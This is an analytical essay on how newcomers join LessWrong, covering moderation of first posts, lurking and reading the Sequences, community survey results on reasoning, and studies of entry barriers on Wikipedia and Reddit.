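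The queue was still official policy in August 2026, when the notice shown to non-members, *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, promised a decision within three days. The notice gives no figures for submissions or waiting times, so it is weak evidence that the administrators meet that deadline. One administrator has described an earlier period when nobody was paying active attention to promoting posts or adding members. The team has also become busier. In its 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that new content on LessWrong had more than tripled and that the work of enforcing the site's AI policy had risen drastically.

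According to the notice, a submission will appear on LessWrong whether or not the Alignment Forum accepts it. This is probably out of date for newcomers, because LessWrong's moderators now reject many first posts.

Some researchers now want a more conventional way to publish. *An Alignment Journal*, a 2026 plan for a peer-reviewed publication, argues that forums lack depth, filtering and "legible certification", meaning a mark of quality that outsiders recognize. The student had wanted something similar five years earlier. The plan also describes existing academic venues as slow and opaque.

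### People who lurked, hesitated or had posts rejected

Personal stories and the Rejected Content page both leave out people who gave up before writing anything. Personal stories also can't show that lurking caused anyone's success, because people who are patient and already know the subject may both lurk longer and write better. Suppose 1,000 people read LessWrong for a year, 50 of them then post, and 40 of those do well. Someone who read the 50 posters' stories would see a success rate of 80%, but would learn nothing about the other 950 people, or about how the 50 would have done if they had posted in their first month.

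*A decade of lurking, a month of posting* (2023) describes its author's first month of posting, after about ten years of following Yudkowsky's writing and agreeing with nearly all of it. The author started posting after seeing popular posts about AI that seemed confused. They called the experience "overwhelmingly positive", wished they had started sooner, and encouraged other long-time lurkers to join in, provided they understood and respected the community's norms.

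This account gives some support to both sides, since the author was well prepared but thought they had waited too long. Reading was not their only preparation, because they had also been active for years in New York's in-person rationalist community. They also agreed with Yudkowsky, the site's founder, so their experience is a poor test of how the site treats newcomers who don't. One commenter worried that posts like this would discourage people from offering alignment ideas that differed from Yudkowsky's. The author replied that they wanted people to post those ideas so that others could push back on them.

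Other people have described hesitating to post. When Raemon asked for comments on the notice that compares a first post to a university application, one reader said that, as a new user, they would have spent too long revising their first post and might have discarded several usable ideas. Someone suggested that this was the intended effect, but Raemon disagreed because the people who take such messages most seriously may also be the ones whose posts would have been fine. Another user compared the notice to an orchestra audition and said that a musician's lack of confidence to apply isn't the orchestra's problem. Unlike an orchestra, though, LessWrong doesn't have a fixed number of places, so it can publish another good post without turning one away.

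Raemon shared the reader's worry. Submissions had not obviously fallen after the notice's first week, but that rules out only a large drop. If LessWrong received 35 first posts in a typical week, the count would often vary by about six by chance, roughly the square root of 35. The notice could deter three careful writers a week without anyone detecting it, especially while interest in AI was bringing in new writers.

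Some hesitant people do post in the open threads. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, a long-time lurker who had recently studied psychology found the karma system intimidating. A regular advised them to "just" comment more, because people often hold back interesting thoughts, assuming that what is obvious to them is obvious to everyone. In *Open Thread Summer 2026*, an engineering student from Iraq had wanted to post for a while but felt they had nothing worth a full post. Both eventually wrote an introduction, so they are probably less hesitant than the people who never post.

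A sponsor can make it easier to start posting. In the winter thread, the co-organizer of a research fellowship invited its fellows to introduce themselves under a comment, explaining that everyone needs a bit of karma to get started. One fellow had been lurking since 2023 and another since 2024, while a third had known about LessWrong for only about a year. The fellows had an experienced user to vouch for them and research to write about, which most newcomers lack.

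Rejection may be kinder than publication for people whose first posts do badly. One newcomer found the downvotes and criticism of their early posts jarring, although they later agreed the posts had not been good enough. They would have preferred a clear rejection to "a death by a thousand cuts". This supports Ruby's case for rejecting more, but the newcomer also wanted friendly advice and a place where willing users could help improve a rejected post.

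A user whom LessWrong banned gave a much less favorable account on the EA Forum. They had submitted a proposal for measuring AI alignment, were told it was too simple, added detail, and were then told it was too complex. A moderator eventually told them not to expect approval for any version of it as a first post. The user tried private messages, then email, and finally a comment in an open thread, after which the moderators banned them. They accused LessWrong of gatekeeping and asked how many others it had turned away the same way.

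An EA Forum reader replied that the rejected post seemed "pretty scattered", which made it hard to follow and therefore hard to give feedback on. The user thanked the reader, agreed that the paragraphs could be better ordered, and said they would have edited the post if they had received such feedback earlier. The reader had only skimmed the post but reached much the same view as the moderators, so the rejection was probably reasonable, even if the feedback was confusing. The moderators' side is missing except for the sentences the user chose to quote.

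A researcher from Japan had better luck in *Open Thread Summer 2026*. They outlined a planned post there, using an AI model to help translate it into English, and asked for reactions. One regular had "absolutely no idea" what two of the main phrases meant, so the researcher explained them again with an example about green apples. Another warned that the automatic filter would probably block the post and recommended attaching the Japanese original. The researcher attached it, but a moderator still rejected the post. The researcher then wrote a different, shorter post, which LessWrong published. They had learned what LessWrong would publish by asking and trying again, which is some evidence that conversation teaches newcomers faster than silent reading.

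Lurking may be better for learning customs. The user who recommended "lurking moar" in 2024 only suspected that it helped and gave no examples, but another user in the same discussion gave a plausible one. Moderators had limited how often this second user could post, and the user suspected the reason was an April Fools' joke about a movement that would maximize happiness over the next 25 years and drop long-term goals such as alignment. The joke had upset people, and the user later realized that it didn't suit LessWrong's culture, which a few months of reading might have made clear.

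A third user in the discussion had missed much more direct signals. They had assumed they only needed to keep their karma positive and avoid anything that would get them banned from an ordinary Reddit forum. Moderators had told them privately that most people didn't seem to find their comments helpful enough, and that their typical comments "aren't amazing". They had not taken this to mean that the moderators thought the site would be better off with fewer of the user's comments, and said they needed such things spelled out. Someone who misses a private warning may not learn much from lurking either.

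## What surveys and experiments show

LessWrong users have surveyed their community since 2009, usually asking how much of the Sequences people have read. The newest published results are for 2024. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* stayed open until January 2026. Its author planned to publish an analysis that month, but LessWrong's *Surveys* page still listed no results from it in June 2026.

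### How much people have read

| Survey | Respondents | Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | Had never posted or commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,503 | 28% | 50% |
| 2023 | 558 | 38% | 42% |
| 2024 | 279 | 41% | 33% |

The share of readers probably rose because the most committed users kept answering the surveys while others stopped, not because people are reading more. The number of respondents fell by four fifths in ten years, and the number who had read nearly everything fell from 427 to 111. Lurkers are probably undercounted too, since someone who has never registered an account is unlikely to answer about a hundred questions. Screwtape, the volunteer who runs the surveys, didn't believe the 2024 result that 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the front page, which is far more than could be true of users in general.

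The 2024 survey answers show that people follow the norm loosely. Of the respondents, 183 had posted or commented, but only 111 had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, so at least 72 had posted or commented without finishing them. Twenty-six respondents had never looked at the Sequences or had never heard of them. The share who haven't finished is probably higher among all users who post, because committed users are more likely to take the survey.

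### Whether readers reason better

Several of the surveys test reasoning, which the Sequences are meant to improve, and their analysts compared people who had read a lot with people who had not. The surveys don't measure the quality of people's posts.

The 2012 survey included questions adapted from research on cognitive biases. One analyst combined five measures of involvement with LessWrong: reading the Sequences, karma, years in the community, meetup attendance, and use of the site. More involved people showed less bias on three of the four or five questions that allowed a comparison, and this held after the analyst controlled for IQ and test scores. They did no better on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to influence a later estimate. When people estimated a height, each extra 100 feet in the number they had seen first raised the more involved group's estimates by about 17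 feet, compared with 9 feet for the less involved group.

In 2014, 1,141 people answered ten factual questions and gave a probability that each answer was right. The sum of a person's probabilities is the number of correct answers that person expected. On average, people expected 4.79 and got 4.40, so they were overconfident by 0.39 of a question. The 357 who had read the Sequences expected 4.69 and got 4.46, a gap of 0.23. They were somewhat less overconfident than the whole sample, but only by about a sixth of a question. People with high test scores had an even smaller gap, 0.15, whether or not they had read the Sequences.

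Screwtape tried again with predictions from the 2023 survey, using the Brier score. For each prediction, p is the probability a person gave and o is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is

Brier score = average of (p − o)².

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The 80 people who answered all the questions averaged 0.213, and the 35 of them who had read nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212. Those 35 differed from the other 45 by about 0.002, and chance alone would commonly produce a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between groups of that size. The best scorer had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and the worst had read nearly all of them. But the test had only about six questions, so it could easily miss a modest benefit.

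The most favorable result for reading comes from the 2024 survey, in which Screwtape tested for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. People born on odd and even dates got different versions of the survey. One version asked for the separate probabilities of Trump's tariffs and of cuts by DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, and the other asked for the probability of both together. The average answers are below, and the second row is calculated from the published figures for readers and for the whole sample.

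| | Cuts alone | Tariffs and cuts together |
|---|---|---|
| Had read nearly all of the Sequences | 22.7% (45 people) | 19.1% (48 people) |
| Everyone else | 23.5% (56 people) | 30.4% (73 people) |

Readers correctly gave the pair a lower probability than the cuts alone, while everyone else gave it a higher one. The difference is about 10 points, roughly twice its standard error, which would be fair evidence if Screwtape had made only this comparison. But Screwtape compared half a dozen groups on several tests, called the exercise a fishing expedition, and should have expected one or two results like this by chance. The Sequences also discuss the conjunction fallacy by name, so readers may have recognized the question, which is a real but narrow benefit of reading.

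On a third test, readers did no better than other respondents. Screwtape asked for four values that should fit together, including what a LessWrong subscription is worth in dollars and how a month of LessWrong compares with a month of chatbot use. If someone's answers are consistent, converting each value into the next and then back to the first gives the value they started with. The median respondent was off by a factor of 33, and the median reader by a factor of 38. The test was rough, because the wording varied between questions and a fifth extra point of IQ may be worth less than the first. Screwtape repeated it with consistent wording in the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*.

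In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), Screwtape argued that if there is a real art of rationality, at least parts of it should be testable, and skilled practitioners should beat newcomers by enough to make people say "hot dang look at that chart". Any differences associated with reading the Sequences in the surveys are small and fall well short of that standard. The people who took part are also unusual even among newcomers, since they all found a LessWrong survey and chose to complete it.

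### The patience problem

Even if people who read first wrote much better posts, that would not show that reading was the cause. Around 2017, the team redesigning LessWrong interviewed several solid posters from earlier years. Most had spent months lurking and reading the Sequences before they wrote anything, and a team member concluded that something really good happens to people who read the Sequences from front to back. A commenter replied that patience could explain both the reading and the good posts. The same objection applies to personal stories about lurking.

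Differences in patience could make newcomers who read the Sequences much more likely to write a good first post, even if reading has no effect on their writing. Suppose that half of 1,000 newcomers are patient. Of the patient ones, 60% read the Sequences, and 60% write a good first post whether or not they have read the Sequences. Of the impatient ones, 10% read them, and 20% write a good first post, again regardless of reading. There are then 350 readers, of whom 190 (54%) write a good first post, and 650 non-readers, of whom 210 (32%) do.

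Controlling for intelligence, as the 2012 analysis did, doesn't solve this, because a clever person can be impatient. Another user suspected that people who were more attached to LessWrong had taken more care over the 2012 survey, and checked by counting how many questions people had skipped. Those who got the first bias question right had skipped 16.7 on average and those who got it wrong 17.7, a difference small enough to be chance. That is some evidence against the suspicion, at least for one question, but counting skipped questions is a crude way to measure care, and it measures patience even less well.

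Screwtape accepted that selection effects could explain all the survey comparisons. The usual remedy is to choose at random who does the reading, but Screwtape pointed out that nobody can realistically pay random people to spend six years on LessWrong and see what happens.

### What barriers do on other sites

Smaller barriers on other sites have been easier to study because either a rule changed on a known date or a computer could randomly choose who saw it.

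In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2021) studied 136 wikis that began requiring an account to edit. Creating an account takes a minute or two and teaches the contributor nothing. Bad contributions fell, but so did good ones, including those from people who already had accounts, and most of the lost contributions were good. This is the best evidence for the worry that LessWrong's expectations put off people who would have written something useful.

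How well this result applies to LessWrong depends on what share of submissions are good. Suppose a barrier stops half of the bad contributions and a fifth of the good ones. On a wiki where 90 edits in 100 are good, it stops 18 good edits and 5 bad ones. In spring 2023, LessWrong's moderators were rejecting roughly four out of five comments from newish users. If their judgments were right, the same barrier would stop about 4 good comments and 40 bad ones out of every 100 those users submitted.

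That looks like a much better trade-off, but LessWrong also reviews first submissions, so readers would never have seen most of those 40 anyway. The barrier mainly saves moderators' time. At about a minute per comment, LessWrong would lose 4 good comments to save 40 minutes. Whether that is worth it depends on how good the 4 are and whether moderators can spare the time.

Review before publication seems to do less harm than its critics feared. For *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and Hill (2022) studied records from 17 large Wikipedia language editions, several of which had adopted FlaggedRevs. This system hides edits by less trusted users from ordinary readers until an experienced user approves them. Communities had objected that it would make contributing less enjoyable for newcomers and distract established members with extra work. The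 researchers found that the system was very effective at hiding poor edits. They also found some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts, but its effects on the number and quality of contributions were moderate at most.

This Wikipedia study is the closest match to LessWrong's check of first submissions, and its results are fairly reassuring. They also suggest that review works mainly as a filter, because the quality of submitted edits did not clearly rise, as it should have if waiting for approval had taught people to edit better. However, a LessWrong newcomer has more to lose from a rejection, since a first post can take days to write, while a Wikipedia edit may only correct a date.

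Halfaker and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, examined what rejection does to newcomers over a longer period. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia had been falling since 2007. A drop in the quality of newcomers did not explain the decline, since the share making a good-faith effort had stayed about the same. However, experienced editors, helped by semi-automatic tools they had adopted to cope with rapid growth, were rejecting more of the good-faith newcomers' early work, and those whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. Wikipedia's written rules had also become harder to change, especially for newer editors.

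LessWrong's moderators also raised their standards for newcomers in response to a surge in 2023, which makes the Wikipedia findings worrying for LessWrong. But the Wikipedia study is observational, so some of the newcomers who left after a rejection might have left anyway. Wikipedia also needs a steady supply of editors to maintain its millions of articles, while a discussion forum can do well with a much smaller group of writers. LessWrong would have a problem if its good writers were leaving faster than new ones joined, which its moderators could check in their records.

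### Telling people what to do

Two experiments on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, gave newcomers instructions and had better results. Matias (2019) worked with the moderators of a science forum that had about 13 million subscribers. Software randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would have a comment listing the forum's rules at the top. In those discussions, first-time commenters were over 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and the number of newcomers who commented rose by 70% on average.

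This experiment offers only limited support for LessWrong's notice to new users, although both involve telling newcomers what is expected. The science forum's rules were mostly about harassment, jokes and staying on topic. Newcomers learned from them how other people would have to behave, which may have reassured those who were afraid of abuse. LessWrong's notice is mainly a warning that newcomers' own work may fall short, which may make them feel less welcome. The two messages may therefore affect participation differently.

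The other experiment tested instructions that appear while a person is writing. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), studied a Reddit feature that lets moderators write rules for their own forums. When a draft meets a rule's condition, such as a missing word in the title, the feature can show the writer a message or block posting until the problem is fixed. Writers can then correct the problem before submitting, without a moderator's help.

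The trial covered 97,616 people in 33 forums over 63 days. People who got the guidance wrote more posts that were still up after 72 hours, and other users engaged more with their posts. Moderators had fewer reports to review. The guidance worked about equally well for newcomers and regulars, and it didn't make people post less afterward.

This resembles the 2012 suggestion that regulars should link to the one post that answers a newcomer's point, except that the link would arrive before the mistake. According to *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, a machine-learning classifier could trigger rules of this kind. LessWrong could in principle show the standard reply to anyone whose draft argues that people can just unplug a dangerous AI. This would be harder to do well than checking a title, because the system would also have to recognize drafts that already deal with the standard reply.

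The results fit a pattern in which barriers that only make entry harder lose good contributions along with bad ones, while barriers that tell people what to do can improve contributions without reducing their number. This could be a coincidence, because there are very few studies and the sites differ in other ways. It is also unclear which kind of barrier the reading norm is. Newcomers who read the Sequences learn things that an account requirement doesn't teach, but for those who see half a million words of recommended reading and close the page, the norm has only made entry harder.

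None of these studies tested a requirement nearly as long as the core readings, which take around 33 hours. Reading a list of forum rules takes about a minute. The measures of success were also modest, mostly whether moderators left a Reddit post up or other editors kept a Wikipedia edit. A good LessWrong post is expected to have careful reasoning and something new in it, and a short instruction that gets people to follow a rule may not improve either.

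LessWrong could get part of the answer using Matias's method. It could randomly select half of the people who start a first submission, show them a link to one earlier post on their topic, and compare the percentage of each half who end up with an accepted submission, including those who gave up in the totals. Random selection would spread patient people evenly between the halves, so patience could not explain a difference. If 20% normally succeeded and the link raised that to 30%, about 290 people in each half would probably be enough to detect the increase. The result would apply only to a single short reading, though.
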